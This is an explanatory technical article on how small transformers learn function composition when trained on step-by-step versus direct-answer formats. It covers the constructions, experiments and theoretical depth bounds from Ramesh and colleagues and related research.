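# Step-by-step and direct formats in training transformers to compose functions

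## The task and the two training formats

The step-by-step and direct formats are two ways to write function composition as training text for a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. Composing functions means applying several in a row, each to the output of the one before. A training sequence in the step-by-step format contains every intermediate output and then the final one, while a sequence in the direct format contains only the final output. Researchers train small transformers on one format or the other, then test them on chains of functions absent from the training text. Transformers trained on the step-by-step format often handle these chains, while those trained on the direct format often fail.

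The comparison in this form comes from *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024.

### How a transformer produces text

A transformer works on tokens. In ordinary language models these are words or pieces of words, but here they are single symbols. An autoregressive transformer predicts the next token from all the tokens before it (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). It then adds that token to the sequence and predicts the one after.

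Inside the network every token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass upward through a stack of layers. Each level of the stack has two parts. The attention layer moves information between positions. In simplified form, its output at position i is a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j. The weights αᵢⱼ add up to one and depend on how well the vector at position i matches the vector at position j. If nearly all the weight falls on one earlier token, the layer in effect copies that token's content to the current position.

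The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. In the original transformer of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), it uses the same weights at every position but different weights at each level of the stack. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading of this layer as a key-value memory, in which one set of weights detects patterns in the incoming vector and each detected pattern adds a stored vector to the result. A rule like "a becomes b" fits naturally into such a memory, where it is available at every position but only at that level of the stack.

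A forward pass is one run through all the transformer's layers, and it produces one next token. Because the number of layers is fixed, the transformer can perform only a fixed number of successive operations per token.

Training uses nothing but next-token prediction. For a sequence x₁ … x_T, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ), summed over t from 1 to T − 1

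The network is trained to give high probability to the actual next token. It receives no explicit information that some tokens name functions or that functions can be applied one after another.

### One chain, written both ways

Take an alphabet of three letters and two functions. F1 turns a into b, b into c and c into a. F2 swaps a and b and leaves c alone. The input is "a c b". F1 turns it into "b a c", and F2 turns that into "a b c". As training text:

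```
step-by-step:   F1 F2 | a c b | b a c | a b c
direct:         F1 F2 | a c b | a b c
```

F1 and F2 at the front are task tokens, each naming one function to apply. The letters "a c b" are the data tokens, the string the functions act on. The bars are only for legibility, although some later experiments put a separator token in those places. Task tokens appear in the order the functions are applied, which is the reverse of the mathematical notation F2 ∘ F1.

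The order of the functions matters. Applying F2 first turns "a c b" into "b c a", and F1 then turns that into "c a b". A network that had identified which functions to use but not their order would get this wrong.

The first letter of the final output is a. In the step-by-step format, the model has already written the b that begins "b a c" and can get the a from it with one table lookup. In the direct format, the model has to start from the a in the input and apply both functions within one forward pass. Generating the full sequence takes a direct model three forward passes, one for each output letter, and a step-by-step model six. The count that matters for the comparison, though, is the one Ramesh and colleagues use. They follow a single data token through the chain, which takes one pass in the direct format and one pass per function in the step-by-step format.

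The experimenters train a separate network for each format, using 100,000 sequences written in that format. The networks share an architecture but have different learned weights. The experimenters also call the layouts "prompt" formats, which could wrongly suggest that a single model answers either way depending on how it is asked. Nothing in a direct model's training would lead it to write out "b a c". The comparison therefore concerns what each kind of text teaches a network, not whether clever prompting could change the direct model's answers.

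### The experiment at full size

The strings in the experiments have six data tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of ten, with repeats allowed. That makes a million possible inputs. The functions come from two families. A bijection is a one-to-one lookup table that replaces each token with another, as F1 and F2 do. Ten symbols allow 3,628,800 (10!) such tables. A permutation rearranges the tokens without changing them. For instance, moving the first token to the end turns "a c b" into "c b a". Six positions allow 720 permutations. The experiments use a small selection from each family.

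Any function's output is a valid input for any other, so chains can have any length. Composing two bijections gives another bijection. For example, applying F1 and then F2 is equivalent to using a single table that maps a to itself and swaps b and c. A direct training sequence shows only this merged table.

Most of the experiments use chains with five positions. Each position has four functions of its own, and a shared identity function, which changes nothing, can fill any position that a shorter chain leaves unused (identity padding). That gives 21 functions in all. By the layout above, a full sequence has 41 tokens in the step-by-step format and 17 in the direct format. The network is nanoGPT, a small open-source transformer, with 12 layers and vectors of 120 numbers. Those dimensions imply roughly two million weights, which is tiny for a language model.

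The experimenters vary which chains appear in the 100,000 training sequences. A "random" training set uses a random sample of chains. If the sample holds 100 chains, each appears with about a thousand different strings. A "base" training set contains only chains in which at most one position holds a real function and the rest hold the identity. It tests whether a network that has learned each function only on its own can combine them.

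### Why invent the functions

Ramesh and colleagues open by showing that ChatGPT can combine sums, squares and cubes on request, though not reliably. They think those prompts are unlikely to have been in its training data, but nobody outside OpenAI can check, so a correct answer might come from composing the functions or from remembering the result. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about tests of large pretrained models in general. A random lookup table removes the problem. It has no meaning outside the experiment, so a network could not have learned it elsewhere, and the experimenter has a complete list of the chains in the training text.

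A language model's wrong answers are hard to interpret because the model may have the skill but have misread the instruction. A task token avoids this ambiguity because it names exactly one function. A network can fail to learn which function a token names, but the experimenter will notice because the network will also fail on the chains it trained on.

The functions are deliberately simple. *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* (2018), which used an earlier lookup-table task, points out that applying such a table requires only rote memorization, so all the difficulty lies in finding the compositional structure. The drawback is that the task looks very little like language.

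### Which chains count as new

A composition is unseen if its functions are known but their sequence did not occur in training. In the formal definition by Pruthi and colleagues, training chains come from a set Ω and test chains come from outside it. Suppose there are two more functions, F3 for the first position and F4 for the second, and training covers F1 F2, F1 F4 and F3 F4. Then F3 F2 is unseen, because training included both functions in these positions but never together.

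Models handle new input strings much more easily than new chains. In experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, fully trained models reached 90 to 100 percent accuracy on new strings for the chains they had trained on. The definition of an "unseen" chain is based on function names, so it doesn't account for composition equivalence, where two different chains give the same output for the same input.

Ramesh and colleagues deliberately tie functions to positions. Ordinary training data has similar patterns. In their example, multiplication in web text mostly involves numbers of one to three digits, and models do badly on longer ones. In an in-order composition, every function is at its assigned position. If F1 is assigned to the first position and F2 to the second, F1 F2 is in order, while F2 F1 and F1 F1 are out of order. A chain's displacement is the number of positions holding a function assigned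 elsewhere, which is two for F2 F1 and one for F1 F1.

Each of the five positions has five choices (four functions and the identity), so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 in-order chains. If any of the 21 functions can go in any position, there are 21⁵ chains, a little over four million. An in-order chain may or may not appear in the training set.

### Scoring the answers

Per-token accuracy is the share of output tokens that are correct. Exact match is one if the whole output string is correct and zero otherwise. If the correct answer is "a b c" and a model outputs "a b a", its per-token accuracy is two thirds and its exact match score is zero.

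Ramesh and colleagues average accuracy over the last six tokens, which are the final output in either format, and use 1,000 input strings for each chain. Pruthi and colleagues report exact match. The two measures can differ widely. If a model gets each of six tokens right 90 percent of the time, independently, it produces a fully correct string only 53 percent of the time. Random guessing among ten symbols gets 10 percent of tokens right but the whole string right only one time in a million, so a modest per-token score may reflect little more than guessing.

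The choice of which chains to average over matters at least as much. Some of the accuracies that Ramesh and colleagues report are averages over all 3,125 in-order chains, and Pruthi and colleagues think the direct models' averages probably include both trained and unseen chains. A direct model that had memorized 2,000 of the 3,125 chains and failed on all the others would still score 64 percent on such an average.

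### Where the formats came from

The task derives from the compositional table lookup task in *Memorize or generalize?* (Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni, 2018). The researchers used eight functions, each a random bijection on the eight three-bit strings, and all 64 chains of two functions. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. For every chain, they held back two of the eight input strings for testing. Of 50,000 networks, about 2 percent got more than 80 percent of the held-back cases right.

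In 2018, Liška and colleagues included the intermediate result in their target outputs to make, as they put it, the presence of composition more explicit. They reported in a footnote that the results were stable when they asked for the final output alone, so the choice of format seemed not to matter. But they were testing recurrent networks on new strings under familiar chains, which is a different test from using new chains. *Transcoding compositionally* (2019) also included the intermediate result in the target, and added the input string, so the answer to a two-table problem read "001 010 111".

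The idea of training transformers on intermediate steps goes back to the scratchpad in *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021). Nye and colleagues fine-tuned language models, already pretrained on web text, to add numbers of up to eight digits. Some models trained on sums with the carries written out before the answer, and others on the same sums with answers only. On nine and ten digits, the answer-only models failed completely, while the scratchpad models improved steadily with model size. The later comparison also uses a separate model for each format, but the models in *Show Your Work* started with a good deal of prior knowledge.

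Chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, became a standard technique a month or so later through Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Without training a model, they put a few worked examples, usually eight, into the prompt of a finished one, which then wrote out its own steps before answering. They used the same weights for prompts with and without the steps. The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters, and smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains. The step-by-step networks of Ramesh and colleagues are about 50,000 times smaller and learned to write steps entirely from their 100,000 training sequences.

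## How a step-by-step model computes a composition

A step-by-step model applies one function to one letter in each forward pass. The attention layer fetches the task token for the current function and the letter to apply it to, and the feed-forward layer looks up the result. The next pass uses the same weights and can read this result just as it reads the prompt.

In the earlier example, where F1 and F2 turn "a c b" into "b a c" and then "a b c", the six passes look like this:

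| Pass | Function fetched | Letter fetched | Result | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1 | a | b | b |
| 2 | F1 | c | a | b a |
| 3 | F1 | b | c | b a c |
| 4 | F2 | b | a | b a c a |
| 5 | F2 | a | b | b a c a b |
| 6 | F2 | c | c | b a c a b c |

The letter to fetch is always three places before the slot the model is filling, or six places before with the six-letter strings of the real experiments. The right task token also depends only on the position. It is F1 for the first three passes and F2 for the next three. Attention can therefore follow the same pattern for every string and every chain of a given length.

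In pass 4, the b comes from pass 1, but the lookup would be the same if it came from the prompt or another function. A network that has learned what F2 does to b therefore has what it needs for this pass, even if the sequence F1 F2 never occurred in training. With 21 functions and ten symbols, there are 210 such facts to learn, and together they cover all 3,125 in-order chains.

### A one-layer construction

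Ramesh and colleagues prove that a transformer with a single layer can work this way. Their Theorem C.1 gives explicit weights for a simplified task with three functions and one letter, x. The full sequence is:

F1 F2 F3 x F1(x) F2(F1(x)) F3(F2(F1(x)))

The model generates the last three tokens, so it reads at most six positions. The architecture is also simpler than usual. Attention weights do not have to add up to one, and each vector has separate parts for the token and its position.

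The position part contains a code pᵢ, and the attention weight between two positions is the dot product of their codes. The tokens themselves have no influence on it. The codes of the three task tokens are orthogonal vectors of length one, so they do not match each other. The next three positions reuse them:

p₄ = p₁, p₅ = p₂, p₆ = p₃

Position 4, which holds x, therefore attends to F1. Position 5 holds F1(x) and attends to F2, and position 6 attends to F3. (One sentence of the proof gives the offset as four positions instead of three. That must be a slip, since it contradicts the matrix in the theorem and would require a seventh position.)

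Every position also matches itself, but this adds nothing at the data tokens because another weight matrix lets only task tokens through. The model still keeps x because a residual connection adds each layer's input to its output. After attention, the vector at position 4 is x + F1, with the letter and the function in separate coordinates.

Next comes the lookup. The feed-forward layer has one hidden unit, an intermediate value inside the layer, for every pair of function and letter. The unit for F2 and b should be active only when both are present. One way to achieve this is a weight of +1 for b, −1 for every task token except F2, and 0 for everything else. The unit then receives 1 for the pair F2 and b, and zero or less for any other pair. The layer replaces negative values with zero (an operation called ReLU), which leaves exactly one active unit. That unit adds the output letter to the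 vector and subtracts the two tokens that went into the lookup:

(x + F) + (F(x) − x − F) = F(x)

Only the vector for F(x) remains, so the model outputs that token.

For the first letter of the running example, the prompt is "F1 F2 a". With two functions, the codes are p₃ = p₁ and p₄ = p₂, and the layer needs six hidden units (two functions times three letters). At position 3, attention adds F1 to a. The unit for F1 and a becomes active and turns the sum into b, which the model writes at position 4. The code there matches the code for F2, so attention adds F2 to b, and the unit for F2 and b turns the sum into a, the correct final letter.

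With longer strings, attention has to fetch the letter as well as the function. When the model is about to generate the first letter of "b a c", its current position holds the b at the end of the prompt, but the model needs the a two places earlier, so the lookup has to ignore the b. Ramesh and colleagues note that the construction extends to several letters but do not write that case out. Permutations would complicate this further, because the letter to fetch would then depend on the function as well as the position.

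With one hidden unit per pair, the full experiment would need 21 × 10 = 210 units. In practice the networks needed about 500, close to the 480 in each feed-forward layer of the standard 12-layer network. Ramesh and colleagues conjecture that the extra units make training easier.

### Accuracy on unseen chains

The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. In the experiments, networks trained on about 30 to 100 of the 3,125 in-order chains reached near-perfect accuracy on the full set. Memorization can't explain this, because a network that had memorized only its 100 training chains and guessed on the rest would score about 13 percent. Accuracy was also about the same for all 20 functions other than the identity, so the result isn't due to a small group of easy functions.

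In a variant of the experiment, every position could hold the identity or one of the same four functions. This again allows 3,125 sequences, but only 1,365 of them are distinct, because moving an identity within the chain doesn't change the result. Networks also generalized in this variant, after training on similarly few chains.

Pruthi and colleagues repeated the test with three-layer networks and six bijections on the 26 letters. Their step-by-step models were near-perfect on unseen chains of the same length as the training chains, even by the stricter exact match score. But the models trained on 80 percent of the possible chains, so the result is less informative about how few training chains are enough.

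Networks trained only on single functions (the 21 "base" chains) did poorly on chains of four or five functions. Adding ten ordinary in-order chains was enough for them to generalize to nearly all 3,125. In another experiment, every training chain had the same number of real functions, with the identity in the remaining positions. Networks generalized to most in-order chains only if that number was at least three. With two, accuracy was high in what Ramesh and colleagues call guided generation, but not when the network had to continue from its own outputs. Guided generation presumably means that they supplied the correct earlier outputs. If so, the single steps were mostly right and the errors built up along the chain.

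The failure of the base set is puzzling given Theorem C.1, because that set contains all 210 lookups. It may fail because it also fits a different rule. When only one function in a chain changes its input, a network can get every training token right by applying that function to the original string, without using its own latest output. This rule doesn't work when several functions in a chain change their input. Ramesh and colleagues did not test for this rule, and it can't fully explain the failure, since base-trained networks did better on chains of two or three functions than on longer ones.

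Random training chains had the opposite bias. On average, only one of their five positions holds the identity, and networks trained on 50 of them did worse on chains with few real functions. The order of learning also depended on the training set. Networks trained on the base set plus a few other chains learned short compositions first, while those trained on 25 random chains learned long ones first. With 50 random chains, that order disappeared. These results are all for in-order chains, and accuracy is much lower when functions appear outside their assigned positions.

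One layer is enough in practice, as the theorem suggests. One-layer networks generalized after training on 50 chains. The number of attention heads (separate attention patterns computed in parallel within a layer) made no difference. Very deep networks did worse, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimizing them. They used 12 layers in most experiments mainly to give the direct format the best chance of succeeding.

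Writing out the steps is not enough for a model to generalize to new chains. Ramesh and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on 50 in-order chains in the step-by-step format, using 12 combinations of depth and width. Several scored over 99 percent on the training chains, but the best result on unseen in-order chains was 28.8 percent, where guessing would score 10 percent. Ramesh and colleagues think LSTMs probably do worse than transformers because an LSTM has to keep the task tokens and the current string in its internal state, while a transformer can go back to them through attention.

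### Attention maps and layer readouts

To find out whether trained networks resemble the construction, Ramesh and colleagues examined a one-layer network trained on 50 random chains. They kept the chain fixed and averaged the attention weights over 1,000 input strings. At each step, the network attended to the task token for the current function and the data token that function applies to. Other chains gave the same pattern. As in the construction, the learned vectors for function tokens were orthogonal to those for letters, except for the tokens that stand for the identity.

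To get readouts from a 12-layer network, the researchers took the vector after each attention and feed-forward layer and passed it to the network's output layer, skipping the layers in between. They measured how often the prediction was correct, averaged over 200 chains. Accuracy rose sharply after feed-forward layers near the end of the network and rarely rose after attention layers.

One figure caption in the appendix places the sharp rise after attention layers instead, which is almost certainly a mistake. The main text, the main figure's caption and the appendix's discussion all place it after feed-forward layers. According to the main text, the one-layer network in that appendix figure shows no gain after attention and a large one after the feed-forward layer. The construction also predicts this, because the vector after attention is x + F, and F(x) appears only after the lookup.

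Both kinds of evidence are correlational. Ramesh and colleagues did not alter the attention weights or switch off hidden units to see whether the output changed. The attention map is still fairly strong evidence for the one-layer network, because information from other positions can reach the current one only through attention, and each vector it copies from contains just one token and its position. In the 12-layer network, a vector can mix information from many tokens after the first layer. The readouts also miss anything that a middle layer stores in a form the output layer can't decode. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that deeper networks spread the functions over several layers, and accuracy does rise more gradually there, but they did not locate any particular function.

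Even in the one-layer network, it is unclear how attention finds the right task token. The construction uses position codes. With in-order training, however, the second task token always comes from the second group of functions, and functions in the same group have similar learned vectors. Attention could therefore be selecting either the token at position 2 or a function from the second group. The attention maps would differ only when a function appears in an unusual position.

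### Iteration heads and related circuits

Experiments on similar tasks supply some of the missing interventions. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained two-layer transformers to read a sequence of inputs x₁ … x_L and then write a sequence of states, where each state depends on the previous one and the next input:

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

In the parity task, the state sₜ is 0 or 1 and flips whenever the input xₜ is 1. Function composition has the same form if xₜ is a task token and sₜ is the letter after applying the first t functions.

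The inputs in this experiment varied in length from 1 to 32 tokens, so a network could not rely on fixed position codes to match step t to input t, as in Theorem C.1, and needed a second layer. The first attention layer finds the marker at the end of the input. The first feed-forward layer compares the marker's position with the current one to get the step number t, which the second attention layer uses to fetch xₜ. The second feed-forward layer then computes the new state from xₜ and the previous state, which is the token the model has just written. Cabannes and colleagues call the attention part of this circuit an iteration head.

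To test this, they forced the attention weights into exactly this pattern and blocked every other route, and accuracy stayed perfect. When they removed the attention to the end marker or to xₜ, accuracy fell to nearly random. They also trained a network to copy its input and then retrained only the second feed-forward layer on parity. It reached 100 percent accuracy within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The fetching part worked for the new function unchanged, so in this network the function must have been in the feed-forward layer. In more complex cases, they found it spread over that layer, parts of the second attention layer and the output layer.

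The circuit also made new tasks easier to learn. Parity on its own took about 1,000 epochs, but a network first trained for 200 epochs to compute sx + 1 modulo 11 at each step then learned parity in fewer than 30 more. Cabannes and colleagues think parity is harder to learn from scratch because the order of the inputs doesn't affect the answer, as it does in the other task. Counting the ones is enough, so there are more ways to solve parity correctly, which in their view makes it harder for training to converge on one.

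A network can write correct steps without an iteration head. Some networks with small vectors attended only to every second input position, where the first layer had already merged neighboring tokens. A one-layer transformer also learned to write correct parity steps, so it must have used a different circuit.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied deeper networks and a harder task in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*. The inputs and states are the 60 elements of the group A₅, the even permutations of five objects, and each new state is the product of the previous state and the current input. The researchers used activation patching, which replaces one component's output with its output on a different prompt and measures how the final probabilities change. The late feed-forward layers had a large effect at the position of the last written state. The final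 feed-forward layer alone accounted for 72 percent of the increase in the correct state's score. Attention heads had little effect in this test, although some carried the current input to the position of the last state.

The lookup in Theorem C.1 uses one hidden unit for each pair of input and previous state. In these networks, Zhang and colleagues instead found units that each respond to many pairs, all leading to the same new state. They could match 90 percent of the units in the final feed-forward layer to a particular new state this way. Several units together raise the score of the correct token.

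They also replaced some of the written states with false ones. This had almost no effect on the next prediction as long as the latest state was correct. When the latest state was false, accuracy fell to 0.017. The network clearly depends on the latest state, but this result doesn't show how it handles a false one. It may apply the next input correctly to the false state, or it may just guess, since guessing randomly among 60 elements would give about the same accuracy. It is much less clear whether large language models depend on their written steps to the same degree.

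Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that resembles unseen compositions. Each training sequence used elements from only one subset of the group, while the test sequences combined elements from different subsets. The transformer with written steps generalized perfectly, but an LSTM that output each state right after reading the corresponding input did not. An LSTM that wrote the states after the whole input, as the transformer did, failed to learn the task at all. This fits the view that LSTMs have difficulty with the step-by-step format because it requires going back to earlier tokens.

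### Whether training leads to this mechanism

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, finds a similar mechanism in a one-layer transformer, and not only that such a mechanism exists. The prompts consist of clauses like "x₂ = g₂(x₁)", followed by the values computed so far. The network has no position codes and finds the next function by matching variable names.

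Training in the proof has two stages. First, the feed-forward layer learns to apply a single function while attention stays evenly spread over the clauses. Then the feed-forward weights are frozen, and attention learns from chains of two functions which clauses to focus on. By the end, nearly all of the attention is on the clause with the next function and the clause with the current value. The attention maps of networks in the experiments have two bands that correspond to these clauses.

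The two stages and the assumption that only two blocks of the attention matrix can change make the problem considerably easier. In an ordinary transformer like nanoGPT, all the weights change at once. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, goes further by assuming that the feed-forward layer can apply single steps from the start and never changes. It analyzes only how attention learns to chain those steps. Neither proof shows that ordinary training would divide the work between attention and feed-forward layers like this.

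Huang and colleagues also identify a difficulty that appears in the running example, where F1 and F2 both turn a into b. The prediction for that step is correct whether attention fetches F1 or F2, so the step does not train the network to choose the right one. With 21 functions and only ten symbols, such coincidences are unavoidable. Huang and colleagues call the misleading clauses distractors and find that they leave attention less sharply focused. If exactly one function leads from any given value to any other, their guarantee extends to chains far longer than those in training. Distractors are common if the functions are all the permutations of the values, and the guarantee then extends only to chains longer by a constant factor.

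## How a direct model would have to compute it

A direct model never writes the intermediate "b a c" of the running example. If it computes the first b at all, that b exists only as a vector passed between layers in its single forward pass. Information in that pass moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the lookup that turns this b into the final a must happen in a later layer than the lookup that produced the b.

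Ramesh and colleagues point out that a direct model needs extra copies of functions to apply them in different orders. Applying F and then G requires G to be in a later layer than F, so a network that also handles the reverse order has to learn at least one of them twice. If chains can have any order, every function needs a copy at each depth. For five functions, that makes 1,050 lookups (five copies of the 210 that a step-by-step model needs). A step-by-step model needs only one copy of each function because each new pass starts again at the bottom layer.

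Copies also require more training data. Ramesh and colleagues estimate that a direct model needs about L times as many training chains, where L is the length of the chain. Their estimate assumes that a direct model learns each function from a chain only at the depth where the chain uses it.

### A three-layer construction

Ramesh and colleagues prove in their Theorem C.2 that a transformer with three layers can compose any three functions in one pass. The prompt is F1 F2 F3 x, as in Theorem C.1, but the only output is F3(F2(F1(x))). The simplified architecture is the same too, except that each position code now has three parts, one for each layer. Writing the layer as a superscript, the codes satisfy:

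p₄¹ = p₁¹, p₄² = p₂², p₄³ = p₃³

Position 4 holds x. In the first layer it matches position 1, so attention adds F1 to x. The feed-forward layer then does the same lookup as in the one-layer construction and leaves only F1(x). In the second layer position 4 matches position 2, and in the third it matches position 3. The vector there changes like this:

x → F1(x) → F2(F1(x)) → F3(F2(F1(x)))

(Each task token also matches itself, so its vector doubles in the first layer and triples in the second. The later layers divide by two and three to compensate.)

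For the running example, two layers are enough. The prompt is "F1 F2 a", and the last position holds these vectors:

| Layer | After attention | After the feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + F1 | b |
| 2 | b + F2 | a |

The result is a, the first letter of "a b c". With the prompt "F2 F1 a", the same network correctly computes b and then c. This works because both layers contain all six lookups. If the first layer had only F1 and the second only F2, the network would still get F1 F2 right but would fail on F2 F1 at the first lookup. The theorem uses identical feed-forward weights in every layer, so each layer has its own copy of all the lookups, which the network needs to handle either order.

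Like Theorem C.1, this proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Ramesh and colleagues note that gradient descent can instead arrive at weights that memorize the training chains.

### Knowledge in the wrong layer

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a network lacks the second copy. Kohli and colleagues trained networks on facts about 2,000 invented entities and 200 relations between them. Each relation works like a function from one entity to another, and each fact is one entry in that function's lookup table. The networks saw all 40,000 facts individually during training, plus about 274,000 two-step questions with only the final answer. The researchers kept 5 percent of the facts out of all two-step training questions, then tested the networks on questions that combined two of these held-out facts.

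An ordinary eight-layer transformer never learned to answer two-step questions built from facts that had been held back from the two-step training questions, however long it trained. Readouts from its layers showed that it could find the intermediate entity but not take the second step. It did learn to answer new two-step questions when their facts had appeared in other two-step questions. Kohli and colleagues conclude that nothing in training had pushed the held-back facts into the later layers, where the model needs them for the second step.

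They compared this network with one that ran a block of four layers twice with the same weights. Its computation was also eight layers deep, but everything it had stored was available again in the second run. It learned to answer the held-back questions, though only after about 7,000 epochs. Running the block four times cut this to about 2,000. The comparison is good evidence for the argument about copies, and also shows that adding layers doesn't by itself supply them.

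However, the argument doesn't apply to the in-order chains on which Ramesh and colleagues tested their direct models. In those chains, every function stays at its assigned position, so a network could store each position's functions in a separate layer without needing a second copy. Five layers with 50 lookups each (five choices of function times ten letters) would cover all 3,125 chains.

### Failures on unseen chains

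Ramesh and colleagues still found that 12-layer direct models trained on up to 2,000 of the 3,125 in-order chains of five bijections did not generalize to the rest. Step-by-step models needed about 100 chains to generalize. If the direct format needed only five times as many, as the estimate for copies suggests, about 500 would have been enough.

Shorter chains didn't help. A second experiment used only two bijections per chain, with 25 choices for each, for a total of 625 chains. Networks trained on 500 of them still failed on the other 125.

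Composing the functions is a more compact solution than memorizing the merged tables. A network needs 500 lookups to compose them (two positions × 25 functions × ten letters) and 5,000 to memorize 500 merged tables. The networks learned the larger solution, which they had enough capacity to store.

The direct format sometimes works. When one function was a bijection and the other a permutation, networks trained on 250 chains generalized to all 625. Ramesh and colleagues varied the number of layers in this setting and found that the networks needed at least two or three. This is roughly as expected, because a network must identify the permutation before it can determine which letter to fetch, and one attention layer can't do both in sequence.

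### Fewer layers than functions

Ramesh and colleagues conjecture (Conjecture C.3) that a direct model whose width is polynomial in the number of functions needs on the order of L layers to compose L functions, while a step-by-step model needs a fixed number. (They write O(L), which is formally an upper bound, but the surrounding text makes clear that they mean a minimum.) The conjecture has to limit width because a single layer, if wide enough, could store every chain as a separate merged table. For chains of five drawn from 21 functions in any order, that would take about 41 million hidden units, at one unit for each combination of chain and letter.

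The conjecture rests on the idea that the network has to compute every intermediate output in turn. But composition is associative: one can merge the first function with the second and the third with the fourth, then merge the two results. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, had already used this to build much shallower networks. Take the chain F1 F2 F1 F1:

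```
round 1:   F1 F2        =  a→a, b→c, c→b
           F1 F1        =  a→c, b→a, c→b
round 2:   F1 F2 F1 F1  =  a→c, b→b, c→a
```

The vectors now hold lookup tables instead of single letters. In the first round, each task token's position fetches the table from the position before it and merges it with its own. In the second round it fetches from two positions back, and in the third from four. The number of functions covered doubles each round, so four functions take two rounds and a hundred take seven. The network then looks up the data letter once in the final table. For this chain, a step-by-step model starting from a would write b, a, b and c, while the network that works in pairs gets c without computing the letters in between.

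Liu and colleagues prove this for any system with a finite number of states in which each input symbol changes the state by a fixed rule. Chains of bijections are such systems, with the letters as states. The required depth grows with the logarithm of the chain's length, and the width depends on the number of states but not on the length. Their theorem assumes a fixed starting state. The first letter varies here, but a merged table works for any letter, so Conjecture C.3 seems to be wrong for bijections.

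Training can also find shallow solutions. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-like networks with 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 symbols from 19 such systems, so each network had to compose a hundred functions in one pass. For every system, the best of 20 runs reached over 99 percent accuracy on new sequences, even for permutations of five objects. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the networks merge tables in pairs, and accuracy fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training.

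The important difference from the direct format is that Liu and colleagues trained their networks to output the state after every symbol. The training data therefore showed the result of the first function alone, then of the first two, and so on. When the researchers hid more of these states, transformers sometimes found no good solution, even though the task required the same depth.

Two other constructions use the same doubling on different tasks. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task in which the network follows pointers through a string. One hop goes from the current letter to its previous occurrence and then to the letter right after that. In "baebcabebdea", the first hop from the final a leads to a b, and the second leads from that b to a c. Once each position stores where k hops from it lead, it can read the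 result stored at its destination to find where 2k hops lead. This lets a transformer with causal attention, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, follow k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers.

Trained networks matched this formula closely. Four layers were enough for up to four hops, five for eight and six for 16, and the attention maps resembled the intermediate pointers in the proof. Sanford and colleagues trained each network on a mixture of zero to 16 hops, so it also saw many easy cases. The pointers come from the prompt and change with every string, whereas task tokens refer to bijections that the network has to store as tables in its weights.

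The task in Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, combines both kinds of function, alternating k permutations written out in the prompt with k fixed ones that the network must learn. The first layer merges each fixed permutation with its partner in the prompt, and each further layer doubles the length of the composed sequences, so log₂ k + 1 layers are enough when k is a power of two. This construction requires positions to attend to later parts of the prompt, which causal attention doesn't allow. Wang and colleagues prove that the task is very hard to learn from full-length examples alone, even though a shallow network can express it.

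### Lower bounds

Several proofs limit what a network of a given depth can do, and it's tempting to read them as explanations for the failures of direct models. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove one for a single layer. Their prompt describes two functions in full, for instance who everyone's mother is and what every person's job is, and then asks for the job of John's mother. A layer with H attention heads of dimension d and numbers of p bits can't answer all such questions correctly if

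H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where n is the number of possible inputs to each function.

The proof models the layer as a conversation among three people. Faye knows the second function f, Grace knows the first function g, and Xavier knows the input x and wants f(g(x)). Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace can send g(x). Faye doesn't know which value Xavier will need, so she has to describe her whole function, which takes n log₂ n bits because there are nⁿ possible functions. If her message is shorter, two different functions produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell them apart when he needs a value on which they differ. An attention layer limits the length of Faye's message because it compresses her part of the prompt into d + 1 numbers per head.

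The networks of Ramesh and colleagues are far from this limit. They have 12 heads of dimension ten, so with 16-bit numbers the left side is 2,112 bits, while ten letters need only about 33. The inequality would start to hold at around 260 letters. More importantly, their functions are not in the prompt. Peng and colleagues suspect that networks with more layers have a similar weakness, but their bound covers only single-layer networks.

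Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend the result to any fixed number of layers. They prove that a causal transformer with L layers can't compose L functions from a prompt of n tokens unless its size grows as a power of n, whereas L + 1 layers can do it at a very small size. At first sight this contradicts the constructions with logarithmic depth. The explanation is in how they define the task. Each function after the first takes an extra argument from a query w:

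i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), i₃ = z₃(w₂, i₂), …

The query comes at the end of the prompt, after the functions. With causal attention, the positions that hold z₂ and z₃ can't attend to w, so the network can't merge them in advance. If every position can attend to the whole prompt, on the order of log L layers are enough again. The task tokens in the direct format aren't missing an argument in this way, so a network can merge their functions before it reaches the data.

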